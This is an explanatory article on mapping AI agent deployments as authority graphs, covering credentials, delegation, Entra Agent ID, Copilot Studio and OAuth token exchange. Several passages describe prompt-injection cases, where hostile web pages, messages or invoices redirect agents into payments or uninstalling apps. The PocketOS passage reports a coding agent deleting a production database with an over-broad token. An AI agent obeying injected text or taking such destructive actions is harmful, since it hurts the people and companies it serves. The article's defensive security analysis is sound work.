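# Modeling AI agent deployments as authority graphs

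## Agents, permissions and authority

An authority graph is a directed graph of an AI agent deployment that lets a reviewer compute what each agent could affect, directly or through other parts of the deployment. Its nodes are the agents, the services they call, the credentials they hold and the files they read and write. An edge from one node to another means that control of the first gives a specified kind of influence over the second. The approach comes from computer security, where researchers have used graphs of access rights since the 1970s to work out how far a right can spread. AI agents complicate this analysis because a language model chooses each step, and text from almost anywhere can change its choice. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can determine how far an agent's influence extends before the deployment goes live.

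### What a deployment contains

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies describe such systems as a model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and note that some can create ("spawn") further agents while they run. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into tasks and hands them to subagents, which do the work and report back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window (the text the model works from), tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a read-only research subagent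 alongside an implementation subagent that can edit everything.

A tool server is a service that offers an agent callable functions, such as a database query or a request to another company's system, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, the model can discover and invoke these functions itself. The list of functions a server returns may depend on the authorization sent with the request, so two agents connected to the same server may have different functions available. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

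A credential is a token, key or role whose holder can act with the permissions attached to it. Agents use credentials to identify themselves to services and to one another, so whoever steals an agent's key can act as that agent. A repository stores a project's code and its history, and many teams configure theirs to start a build automatically when the code changes. Repositories often also hold instruction files, which an agent loads as guidance when it starts or while it works. AGENTS.md is a widely used format for these files. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) explains that such a file can give a coding agent the location of the relevant code, the commands to run and the files that need special handling. Kearns also warns against using it in place of access controls. A line that forbids edits to a directory may well keep an agent from making them, but it doesn't remove the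 agent's permission to write there.

In a conventional application, authorization usually attaches to one logged-in user. Surapani and colleagues point out that in an agent deployment, the party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. There is then no single place to look up what "the agent" is allowed to do.

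### Permission and authority

The security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A subject is the smallest unit of computation to which a system can grant distinct access rights, such as a running process. An object is the smallest unit over which it can grant distinct rights, such as a file or another subject. Permission is what a subject may do directly to an object, while authority is what a subject can bring about, either through its own permissions or through permitted interactions with other subjects.

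Their example has two subjects, Alice and Bob, and a file, /etc/passwd, which lists the user accounts on Unix systems. Alice has permission to read the file, but Bob does not. Alice also has permission to talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob can now learn whatever is in the file without anyone breaking a rule of the system, so he has authority to read it even though he lacks permission.

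Bob's authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions (Alice's right to read the file and her right to talk to Bob) and Alice's behavior. If she stops forwarding copies, Bob loses his authority even though no access rights change, so an audit that lists only who may open the file would not detect the change. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's earlier one between *de jure* and *de facto* transfer of rights. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions based on a small object-oriented calculus.

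The distinction between permission and authority is easy to get wrong, and experts still argue over the wording. On a mailing list about capability security, Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, took permission to mean what a policy allows and authority to mean what an actor can actually do. Alan Karp replied that this was a different distinction. If object A may invoke object B, and B updates a database in response, then A has the authority to make that update even if it has no permission on the database. Changing B's code changes A's authority but not its permission. Karp also described a web server where only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. Any visitor who requests the page sees the file's contents, so an analysis of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets.

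In the same thread, Miller wrote that permission never exceeds authority. Matt Rice offered a reasonable counterexample, noting that some systems grant a permission whose holder cannot reach the resources needed to use it. For example, an agent might hold a key that grants permission to delete records on a server its network blocks. Counting that permission in a safety review does little harm, since this errs on the side of caution and a later network change could make the key usable.

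How a program receives its resources also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, cp, gets two file names as plain text and must open the files itself, so it has to run with access to every file its user might name. With the second, cat, the user's shell opens both files and passes it the open connections. Those connections are all cat needs, though today's systems also give it the user's full access. A coding agent that runs under a developer's own account is much like cp. The developer may want it to use only one folder, but it can open anything the developer can.

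Alice is a poor stand-in for an agent in one respect. When she is an ordinary program, a reviewer can read her code and perhaps establish that she never forwards the file. Miller and Shapiro emphasized this possibility, arguing that analyses which treat every program as hostile are safe but too pessimistic, because some small programs exist precisely to limit what others can do. Their argument applies to a simple filter between two agents, but much less easily to the agents themselves, whose next action depends on whatever text the model is given.

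### An example deployment

The following deployment is hypothetical, but its components are common. A software company wants agents to handle requests for changes to its product. An orchestrator, O, takes each request and keeps the company's ticket system up to date. It delegates background reading to a research subagent, R, and programming to a coding subagent, C.

| Label | Component | What it does or permits |
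|---|---|---|
| O | Orchestrator | Delegates to R and C, calls T, loads F |
| R | Research subagent | Reads the web, writes to W |
| C | Coding subagent | Reads W, holds K, loads F |
| W | Shared workspace | Stores the notes and files that R leaves for C |
| K | Token | Lets its holder write to P |
| P | Code repository | Contains F; a change to it starts J |
| F | Instruction file | Gives guidance to C and O |
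| J | Build job | Runs as D |
| D | Deployment role | Can write to B |
| B | Production bucket | Stores the files that the live product uses |
| T | Ticket server | Offers ticket functions to O, acts as S |
| S | Service account | Controls Q |
| Q | Ticket database | Stores the company's tickets |

When R finishes, its notes are in W. C reads them, writes the code and uses K to put the change into P. The change starts J, which builds the product and writes the result to B under the identity D. O has no access of its own to the ticket database, Q. It calls T, which makes the update under the identity S, so O's relationship to the ticket database is roughly that of Karp's object A to his.

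At first the subagents return only a fixed-format status to O, such as a task number and either "done" or "failed". This is more restrictive than usual practice. A Claude Code subagent, for example, returns a written summary, and free text gives a subagent far more room to influence whoever reads it.

R does not load F, which is also realistic. Anthropic documents that Explore and Plan, the two built-in research subagents in Claude Code, start without the project's CLAUDE.md instruction files, while other subagents load them by default. The workspace W is plausible too. Subagents in Claude Code report to the main conversation and cannot message one another, but they can pass state through files. Anthropic mentions relays of subagents that do this, though only to say that a single session is usually cleaner for tightly sequential work.

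R's permissions make a short list:

- read pages on the public web
- write files in W
- return a fixed-format status to O

R has no token, cannot open the repository and has no access to production. Someone who reviewed the subagents one at a time would probably spend much longer on C than on R. But R reads pages written by strangers, and C, which has a token, reads what R writes. *AgentFlow* (2026), a work on static analysis of agent programs, treats such a shared object as a route of influence from the agent that writes it to the agent that reads it. R's own list cannot show whether R can affect B, because that depends on the permissions and behavior of components that are not on the list.

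### Paths, reachability and the reviewer's questions

A directed graph consists of a set of nodes *V* and a set of edges *E*, where each edge is an ordered pair (*u*, *v*) that runs from *u* to *v*. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge runs from each node to the next, and *v* is reachable from *u* if there is a path from *u* to *v*. If one edge runs from *u* to *v* and another from *v* to *w*, then *w* is reachable from *u* even when no edge joins them directly. A graph can therefore represent authority that comes from a combination of separate grants, even if nobody granted it directly.

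Edges in an authority graph point in the direction of influence. Whoever controls the contents of a file influences Alice when she reads it, so the edge runs from the file to Alice. Miller and Shapiro draw permissions instead, so their arrow runs from Alice to the file. In the authority graph, a second edge runs from Alice to Bob. The path from the file through Alice to Bob shows how Bob learns the contents, although he has no permission on the file.

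Surapani and colleagues prefer to keep two graphs, one recording who passed authority to whom and the other recording where content came from and where it can flow. They evaluate the two together when an agent calls a tool. For a question like the one about R and B, a single graph is more convenient, since a route might begin with a text file and end with a credential. Each edge then needs a label for the kind of influence it represents, because the power to put a sentence in front of a model is much weaker than the power to overwrite a file.

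With such a graph, a reviewer can check before launch what a given agent can reach. The reviewer can also find out who can reach production by running the same search with every edge reversed. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose customers are mostly car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent used a token PocketOS had created only for adding and removing custom domains. The token worked across the hosting provider's whole interface, including the command that deletes storage volumes. PocketOS had not known this, and said it would never have stored the token if it had. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, PocketOS was unaware of a permission, one step away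 from the agent. Finding it required an accurate record of what the token allowed, but no search for longer paths.

Longer routes are harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owners check its permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The tool on its own would have passed most reviews. The guidance recommends threat modelling during deployment planning, and isolation to limit how far a failure spreads.

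An agent's effective authority is the set of actions and resources that a search of the graph shows it can reach, under stated assumptions. A path in the graph shows that influence is possible, but not that it will occur or even that one piece of data could travel the whole path. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore uses reachability between agents as a conservative screening condition, not as a trace of data. The absence of a path is more useful to a reviewer who has to approve a launch, but it is only as reliable as the graph's list of nodes and edges.

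## What becomes a node: agents, identities, credentials and files

The table for the example deployment reflects several decisions about what counts as a node. The token K is separate from the coding subagent C, which holds it, and the deployment role D is separate from the build job J, which runs under it. The repository P is a single node no matter how many branches it has. These decisions affect the result of a path search, because the search can leave a node by any of its outgoing edges, whichever edge it arrived by.

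Two things need separate nodes if someone could control one without the other, or if they lead to different nodes. C and K need separate nodes because a thief who copies K can write to P without touching C. The ticket database Q and the production bucket B need separate nodes even if one administrator controls both, because only B feeds the live product. Otherwise, one node is enough. For example, two notes in the workspace W with the same readers and writers can share the node W.

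In *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, Robbins (2025) reasons similarly about BloodHound, a tool that searches a company's accounts and computers for routes an attacker could take. A company that issues its own digital certificates has a directory entry for the issuing service and a computer that runs the service and stores its private key. An attacker who takes over the computer may be able to sign certificates and log in as any user, but full control of the directory entry does not give access to the key. Robbins adds the computer to the graph because a graph with only the directory entry would omit that route.

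Not every object needs a node. Windows creates a token when a user logs on, and an attacker who controls the computer can reuse it. BloodHound has no nodes for these tokens because its collector works remotely and cannot read a token's access list, and because a single edge from the computer to the user represents the same outcome. Robbins' principle is to model what the authorization system will allow and leave out how the system works internally. By the same reasoning, an authority graph needs no node for the network connection between the orchestrator O and the ticket server T.

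### Node types for an agent deployment

| Node type | Why it needs its own node | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | Whoever edits it changes every later run | The stored setup of O, R or C |
| Running agent | Text it reads may redirect that run alone | One session of C |
| Identity | It has permissions, and several programs may use it | S, D |
| Credential | Anyone who copies it can use it without the agent | K |
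| Tool server | Whoever controls its code controls all its tools | T |
| Single tool | Tools on one server can need different rights | "Update ticket" on T |
| Data store | Programs with no other connection may share it | W, Q, B |
| Repository | It has its own rules for who may change what | P |
| Instruction file | Whoever edits it can steer the agents that load it | F |
| Job runner | It runs other people's code under its own identity | J |
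| Human approver | One person may control several checks | None so far |

An agent definition is the stored prompt, choice of model and list of tools, while a running agent is one session that uses them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two in a graph called Agent-BOM, which has a static layer for capabilities and a runtime layer for the states that develop as an agent works. In the example, a malicious web page might mislead the research subagent R for the rest of a session, but someone who edits R's definition changes every later session too. Before launch there are no sessions, so one node has to represent all future runs of a definition. Other nodes are harder to anticipate because a call through an unchanged tool can create a new credential or account, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out.

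A tool can both receive and exert influence. Surapani and colleagues note that a tool endpoint is both a target of authorization and an untrusted source, because the agent needs permission to call it and then reads whatever it returns. A human approver is less obviously a node, because the approval itself belongs on an edge as a guard, a check that must pass before anyone can use the edge. But the same person may approve actions for several agents, and whoever takes over that person's account can pass all of those checks.

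*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a shorter list of four kinds of node: users, agents, tools and the document databases from which a system retrieves text for its model. These are enough for the paper's purpose of following information between components while a request runs. In one example, an agent reads a text message containing a malicious instruction and passes the instruction to another agent that can uninstall apps. But without a node for credentials, such a graph could not show what a thief could do with K.

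### The agent and its identity

Companies manage their accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory service in which each company's directory is called a tenant. Programs have accounts there too, which Microsoft calls service principals. Entra Agent ID extends the system to AI agents. A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent, and a blueprint principal represents that blueprint in a particular tenant. Each agent has an agent identity, the account it normally uses, and sometimes also a user account with a mailbox.

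According to Microsoft, the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions. The agent identity cannot log in by itself. A service presents the blueprint's credential and, after a token exchange, receives a token for the agent identity it will use. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Each agent identity is also a service principal and can have its own roles.

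Microsoft describes a company with five sales agents created from a single blueprint, each for a different region or type of customer. Suppose only the agent for enterprise customers may read contracts. A single node for all five would give the agent for startups a false path to contracts. Five identity nodes without the blueprint would avoid that error but omit a real path, because anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as any of the five agents.

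An audit of roles could easily overlook the risk from a blueprint, because Microsoft does not let blueprints hold roles in Azure RBAC, the system that controls access to its cloud resources. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports no such restriction on agent identities, which can hold even the powerful Owner role.

Only some kinds of control over a blueprint extend to its identities. Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who could change the new objects, and only 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners could perform every action tested on it, including adding credentials. Its sponsors, who are accountable for the agent, had no technical control beyond adding more sponsors.

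The blueprint principal also needs its own node, most clearly when one company publishes a blueprint and another uses it. The blueprint stays in the publisher's tenant, while the principal and the agent identities are in the customer's. Datadog Security Labs warns that a secret the publisher adds to the blueprint also works for the customer's agents. The customer's graph therefore needs a node for the blueprint, even though the customer doesn't control it, and a note that the customer doesn't know all the edges into it.

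An agent identity inherits a permission only if its blueprint allows the inheritance and an administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint principal. Compass Security found that inherited permissions do not appear on the identity, so a collector that reads only the identity will miss them.

The agent, meaning a program and its instructions, is separate from all of these accounts. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that use the credentials of the employee who made them. A co-author who can edit such an agent's instructions can influence what it does under that employee's identity, without having the employee's credentials. Someone with a blueprint's credential can also act as an agent identity while the agent itself is switched off.

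### Nodes that are too large, and nodes that are missing

In the example deployment, any change to P starts the build job, so one node for the repository is accurate. Many teams instead protect a main branch, which accepts only changes that a person has reviewed, and let developers and agents write freely to other branches. Suppose that K could write only to the unreviewed branches and that J started only when the main branch changed. With a single node for P, the graph would have edges from K to P and from P to J, and a search would wrongly find that C can put code into production without anyone's approval. Using one node for the main branch and another for the rest would remove this false path, because the only route between the two nodes passes through a reviewer.

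A reviewer who has dismissed twenty false paths is likely to read the next path less carefully. Someone may also try to remove the false paths by deleting the edge from K to P, but this would remove real paths too, including any that lead from an unreviewed branch to an agent that reads it.

Tool servers raise a similar problem. Suppose server T offers one tool that reads a ticket and another that deletes a whole project. A single node for T can't record that the two tools need different rights. Giving T the stronger right makes every agent that can read a ticket appear able to delete projects, while giving it the weaker right hides the deletion tool. Each tool therefore needs its own node, and so does the server, because an attacker who compromises the server's code gets all of its tools at once. The scanner agent-bom makes these distinctions in its reports, linking a vulnerable software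 package to the MCP server that loads it, then to the server's tools and credentials, and finally to the agents that can call the server.

A graph that omits an instruction file also hides the people who can influence agents by editing it. Suppose the company's technical writers can edit text files in P, including F, but no code. Without a node for F, the graph has no path from the writers to any agent, and they appear to be the least powerful people in the company. But C and O both load F, so a writer, or someone who has stolen a writer's password, can add guidance that the agent writing the code will read. The writers need a node as well, or at least F needs an edge from whichever group may edit it.

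### Properties and shared identifiers

Each node should have a stable identifier. BloodHound once used names such as DOMAIN ADMINS@CONTOSO.COM as identifiers, but such names aren't guaranteed to be unique, and Robbins explains that it now mostly uses the security identifiers that Windows relies on. Usernames, email addresses and hostnames are fine as labels but make poor identifiers. In Entra, an agent identity has both a system-generated object ID and a display name that people can change. A credential such as K needs an identifier other than its secret value, or anyone who can open the graph can use the token.

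An owner, in Microsoft's terms, can change the blueprint, so recording the owner as a property isn't enough. The graph needs a node for the owner and an edge from that node to the blueprint. A sponsor's name can be a simple property, since it tells the reviewer whom to ask.

A reviewer also needs to know why the graph contains each node. *FAVA* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions with a logic solver, stores the evidence for each edge and whether it was observed, inferred or set by policy. The same record is useful for nodes, because a reviewer can be more confident in a tool server that appears in a live configuration than in one that appears only in an old design document.

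BloodHound adds a "lastseen" time to each node when it imports the data. *OpenGraph Nodes*, by BloodHound's maker SpecterOps, says this overwrites any value already there. Nodes from a month-old scan imported today will therefore look fresh unless the collector saved the collection time under another name.

Identifiers also make it possible to join separate graphs. If a scan of agents and an existing cloud graph use the same identifier for an account, a path can reach the account in one graph and continue in the other. In BloodHound's format, each end of an edge can refer to an existing node by its identifier or by properties such as a hostname. SpecterOps recommends identifiers where possible and plans to remove an older method that matched nodes by name. A wrong match would connect an agent to somebody else's account, and a missed match would prevent the path from continuing into the cloud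 graph.

The BloodHound extension that Shamir describes connects each agent identity to its service principal in the existing Entra graph, so that paths can continue into Azure. An agent's optional user account has a different ID and needs a separate node. Collectors in SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* could fill in more of the example. GitHound maps permissions on GitHub, and SecretHound links the secrets that scanners find to the Azure, GitHub or Google Cloud graphs. Cartography, an infrastructure mapping tool, can also join data by creating one general node for a person and linking it to that person's accounts in different systems, as its *Ontology Schema* explains. This helps when those systems share no identifier.

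An incident in early 2026 shows why agents should be in the same graph as other identities. The security company Silverfort found that the Agent ID Administrator role, meant for managing agents, could also take ownership of ordinary service principals. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) records that Microsoft had fixed this in all its cloud environments by April 9. A graph of agents alone would have left out the service principals at risk. A joint graph would have included them, but probably without an edge from the role to them, because the role was never supposed to have that access.

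### The node kinds in AIHound

AIHound, a scanner from the security company Netwrix, searches a computer for credentials that AI assistants have stored there and can export the results to BloodHound. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* lists nine kinds of node:

- credentials, configuration files, environment variables and the operating system's credential stores
- MCP servers, AI services and network endpoints
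- AI coding assistants, under the name "AITool"
- data stores, such as conversation histories

Netwrix's *AIHound* puts the number of registered kinds at 14, so the nine may not be the full set.

AIHound divides storage places more finely than the eleven types above. This makes sense for a tool that looks for leaks, because the people and programs that can read a text file may differ from those that can read a system keychain. It also has a query for secrets that appear in more than one place. If two files each held a copy of K, an authority graph would show two file nodes leading to a single credential, since either copy gives the same access to P.

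The name "AITool" refers to a whole assistant such as Claude Code, not to a function that an agent calls. The nine kinds don't include individual callable tools, agent identities, repositories or human approvers. They also don't include instruction files, because "ConfigFile" covers only configuration files that contain credentials. A scan of the machine where C runs could therefore find K and the file that stores it, but its results would not include F or J.

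## Edges for invocation, delegation and borrowed identity

If a scan finds the token K on the machine where the coding subagent C runs, the graph gains a node for K and an edge from C to K, because C can use K. Edges in an authority graph point in the direction of influence. Robbins follows the same convention for BloodHound, where every edge is one-way and must match the direction of access or attack.

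Configuration often stores these relationships in the opposite direction to the edges. An agent's sharing settings list the people who may use it, but the edges run from those people to the agent. Two nodes can also influence each other, which takes two edges with different labels. If an employee builds an agent that works under her account, one edge runs from her account to the agent because she can change it, and another runs from the agent to her account because it acts with her permissions.

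### Five kinds of edge

| Edge | What control of the source gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke | Choice of the input to one run of the target | O to T |
| Edit | Power to change the target's instructions, tools or settings for all later runs | A developer to C's definition |
| Delegate | Power to give the target a task, sometimes with authority to carry it out | O to R, O to C |
| Hold a credential | Use of everything the credential opens | C to K |
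| Act as | Use of an identity's permissions, through the actions the source can take | T to S, J to D |

Ordinary permissions, such as K's right to write to the repository P, supply the remaining edges.

When the orchestrator O calls the ticket server T, it sends only a request, and T answers under an identity it already has. Delegation asks the receiver to act on somebody's behalf and may pass on authority, so the edge needs a note of any authority passed with the task. O passes no authority to C, which already holds K. If an orchestrator handed its own token to every subagent, each one could access everything the token opens.

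*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a work on how authority passes between systems, formally defines the privileges of such a token *t* as Priv(*t*), a set of pairs (*o*, *r*) in which *r* is a right over object *o*. Whoever holds *t* may exercise every right in the set. Possession alone doesn't tie the token to the request or task it was issued for.

Acting as an identity can give much less access than holding its credential. T acts as the service account S, but O never receives S's password and can make only the changes that T's functions allow. But someone who took over T's code could do anything S can.

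### Using an agent and editing it

A graph with a single "has access" edge would not distinguish the right to chat with an agent from the right to co-author it. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* describes how Copilot Studio users can share an agent for chat with individuals, security groups or the whole organization. They can also share it with named individuals for collaborative authoring, which lets those people view, edit, configure, share and publish the agent, but not delete it. Co-authors can always chat with the agent.

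Suppose an agent looks up the status of customers' orders. A user with permission only to chat might trick it into revealing another customer's order, but its instructions and tools stay the same for the next conversation. A co-author could rewrite the instructions or connect the agent to a different table, which would affect other people's conversations with it. Co-authors can also share the agent, which adds people to the graph.

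Co-authors may also see secrets. In a list of ten common misconfigurations, Microsoft (2026) warns that agent builders, whom it calls makers, sometimes paste keys or connection strings into an agent's topics or actions. Anyone who can view the agent's definition may then be able to copy them.

Giving each agent only one node would erase these differences, because a path search can leave a node by any outgoing edge. Separate nodes for an agent's definition and its runs preserve them. An edit edge leads to the definition, an invoke edge leads to the run, and another edge leads from the definition to the run. The definition also has an edge to any pasted key. A co-author can then reach the key and everything a caller can reach, but a caller has no path to the definition. If the key is in text that the model reads, a caller may be able to get the agent to reveal it, so the run also needs an edge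 to the key.

Copilot Studio also has an Analytics Viewer role, whose holders can see usage figures but cannot edit or share the agent. This role seems to be non-traversable in SpecterOps's sense, meaning that nobody can abuse it to take control of the node at its end. A strict reading of that test might also exclude invocation, because a caller doesn't take over the agent. But an authority graph still needs a traversable edge for invocation, since the caller supplies input to a program that may be using somebody else's permissions.

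### The path through the maker's credentials

In a case that Shamir describes, those permissions belong to the agent's maker. A low-privileged employee has no direct access to the company's sensitive Azure resources, while the maker legitimately needs such access for work. The employee can reach the resources in three steps:

1. The employee invokes a Copilot Studio agent that the company has shared for chat.
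2. The agent acts as the maker, who set up its tools to use the maker's own credentials.
3. The maker's account has permission to use the Azure resources.

Azure checks the maker's permissions, which allow the action. It doesn't check the employee's permissions, because the access control system has no information that the identity changed along the way. Someone who reviewed the three settings separately could reasonably approve all of them.

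A caller can use the maker's permissions only through the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool searches SharePoint documents cannot delete a server in Azure, even if its maker can. The graph is therefore more accurate if an acts-as edge starts at each tool that uses the maker's credentials and records which operations that tool offers. A co-author might reach more of the maker's permissions than a caller can by reconfiguring those tools.

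This arrangement is common enough for Microsoft to include it among the ten misconfigurations. Copilot Studio generally sets tools to use the end user's credentials and warns makers who change this, but Microsoft notes that certain tools default to the maker's credentials. Makers may also choose their own credentials for convenience during testing and then publish the agent unchanged.

Administrators can forbid maker-provided credentials. According to Microsoft, all tools in the affected environment then immediately require the end user to sign in. The acts-as edge now leads to the caller's own account, so the employee gains no access to Azure. However, agents running on a schedule or in the background fail, because no user is present to sign in. A company that wants such agents has to give them a stored identity, and the graph has to include that identity.

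In a variant of this case, the maker also turns off authentication for callers. Anyone with the link can use the agent, so the path starts at a node for anonymous callers instead of at the employee. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge. Public access may be deliberate, and one team may review it while another reviews the agent's outgoing identity. If the graph has one shared node for anonymous callers, with an edge to every public agent, a reviewer can find all such bridges with a single search.

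Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent that a support team member builds and connects to an internal database. The team member decides that the agent needs no authentication because it is "only" for colleagues. As a result, an outsider with the link may be able to query the database, and nothing in the agent's simple instructions would alert a reviewer to this.

An agent may also pass work to a Power Automate flow, an automated sequence of steps. That flow may start a child flow with its own stored connections, so each flow needs its own acts-as edges. The final access decision may not depend on the original caller's identity.

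### Whose permissions apply

The maker-credential path is an instance of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for somebody who lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* recounts the classic case. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without permission to change the billing file in that directory named that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

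A system can apply the caller's permissions, the agent's own permissions or the intersection of the two. Let *P*(*u*) be the permissions of the caller *u*, *P*(*a*) those of the identity that agent *a* uses, and *E* those that apply to the request. Suppose that:

- *P*(*u*) = {read tickets, edit tickets, read payroll}
- *P*(*a*) = {read tickets, edit tickets, delete tickets}

| Rule | Formula | Permissions that apply |
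|---|---|---|
| Caller's | *E* = *P*(*u*) | Read tickets, edit tickets, read payroll |
| Agent's own | *E* = *P*(*a*) | Read tickets, edit tickets, delete tickets |
| Intersection | *E* = *P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*a*) | Read tickets, edit tickets |

If an agent acts with its caller's authority, a malicious instruction in a ticket could lead it to read payroll data that it doesn't need for its job. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, rejects this rule because it gives an agent more authority than its task requires. Tallam calls using the agent's own identity the conservative approach, though it may leave the agent unable to finish the work.

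That description holds only if the agent has fewer permissions than its caller. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent with more. A user without access to the human resources database asks for all employees' salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative tasks, supplies them. The Copilot Studio case works the same way, with *P*(*a*) equal to whatever the maker's account allows through the agent's tools.

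When an application acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft's identity platform limits it to the intersection of its own permissions and the user's, so it can never have more privileges than the user (Microsoft, *Configure permission for an application*). Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application with permission to update every profile in a company. Its users still cannot update one another's profiles unless their own accounts allow it. The platform also offers app-only access, in which the application acts as itself. A scheduled agent with no user present has no *P*(*u*) to intersect, so it needs something like app-only access.

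To represent the intersection correctly, the graph needs a node for this caller's use of this agent, with edges only to the permissions in the intersection. An easy mistake is to give the agent one acts-as edge to the caller's account and another to its own account. A path search would then find the union of their permissions, which in the example is four permissions instead of two, including both payroll access and ticket deletion.

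*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the rule to chains of agents. The scope of the participant at position *i* is *S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ₋₁*) ⊓ *S*role(*pᵢ*), where *S*role is what that participant's role allows. A scope lists the permitted resources, action types and data classes, and the combinations of actions forbidden within one session. The operator ⊓ intersects the permissions and merges the forbidden combinations. Software outside the model calculates each scope, so a subagent cannot widen its own.

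The list of forbidden combinations matters because an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, Muruaga's system blocked all 544 data-stealing cases. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of these cases succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of 510 direct-harm cases succeeded, each through a single action within the permitted scope. Narrowing permissions removes paths from the graph, but an agent can still misuse the remaining paths.

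### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation:

- Full delegation lets the agent act for the delegator without limits.
- Scoped delegation covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only in a stated context, such as a particular region.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many further times agents may pass the authority on.
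- Temporal delegation applies only during a set period.
- Group delegation requires several people to authorize it, for example any two of five managers.

The types can overlap. Ibrahim and Li treat temporal delegation as a special case of conditional delegation, and a scoped delegation can have conditions too.

In their example, a user called bob delegates to agent1 for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department's scope, which contains a folder that bob may view. Agent1 may view the folder only while both the delegation and the session are active. This is also an intersection, but it combines bob's delegated access with the scope of the agent's session.

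A graph built before launch has to cover every moment at which such conditions might hold, so the safe choice is to include a conditional or temporal edge and record its condition as a guard. Even an hour is long enough for an agent to do serious damage, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

Depth limits are harder to include because an ordinary path search doesn't count delegations. Under a limit of zero, C could use what it receives from O but not pass it on, while a limit of one would allow one more hop. Ibrahim and Li propose a separate relation for each permitted number of hops. The equivalent in an authority graph is to have a copy of each agent node for each possible number of remaining hops.

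Group delegation needs a composite edge, which represents several permissions that give control only when combined. If two of five managers must approve, ordinary edges from all five would wrongly show that any one of them could authorize the agent. Ibrahim and Li's model has no general way to count approvals, so a trusted check outside the model has to confirm them before the system records the delegation.

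### Delegation chains in OAuth tokens

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes an extension that lets a service trade a token it has received for one that works with the next service. The new token can name the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the earlier actors. If a user's request passes through an orchestrator to a subagent, the subagent's token can name all three.

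Such a token would help someone reconstruct the delegation edges, but it doesn't show that permissions shrank along the way. Muruaga points out that token exchange can record a chain of delegates without any infrastructure that calculates and enforces a narrower scope at each hop. The standard allows a narrower token and suggests limiting scope to protect against abuse, but it leaves the decision to the server that issues the token.

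The standard also tells services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so a service that receives the subagent's token cannot refuse a request on the grounds that the orchestrator had fewer rights. The record of actors may also be unreliable over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the delegation path, and proposes six methods for doing so.

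Surapani and colleagues describe what can go wrong when the scope doesn't narrow. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent but leaves out the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service behind it can verify the caller but can't detect that the request exceeds what the user allowed.

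A delegation edge should therefore record the scope of the token the receiver gets, not the scope the orchestrator's instructions describe. If a reviewer cannot tell whether the scope narrows, the cautious assumption is that the receiver gets all of it.

### Revoking an edge

Removing a delegation edge may not change the receiver's access if the receiver has another source of authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that revokes individual edges of a delegation graph. In VERA, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorization path remains valid.

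Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, express this rule as a difference between two searches. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that a search of graph *G* can reach from its trusted starting points. Revoking edge *e* should remove authority from exactly these agents:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without", so *T* contains the agents that were reachable before the revocation and no longer are. These are the agents for which every authorization path used *e*.

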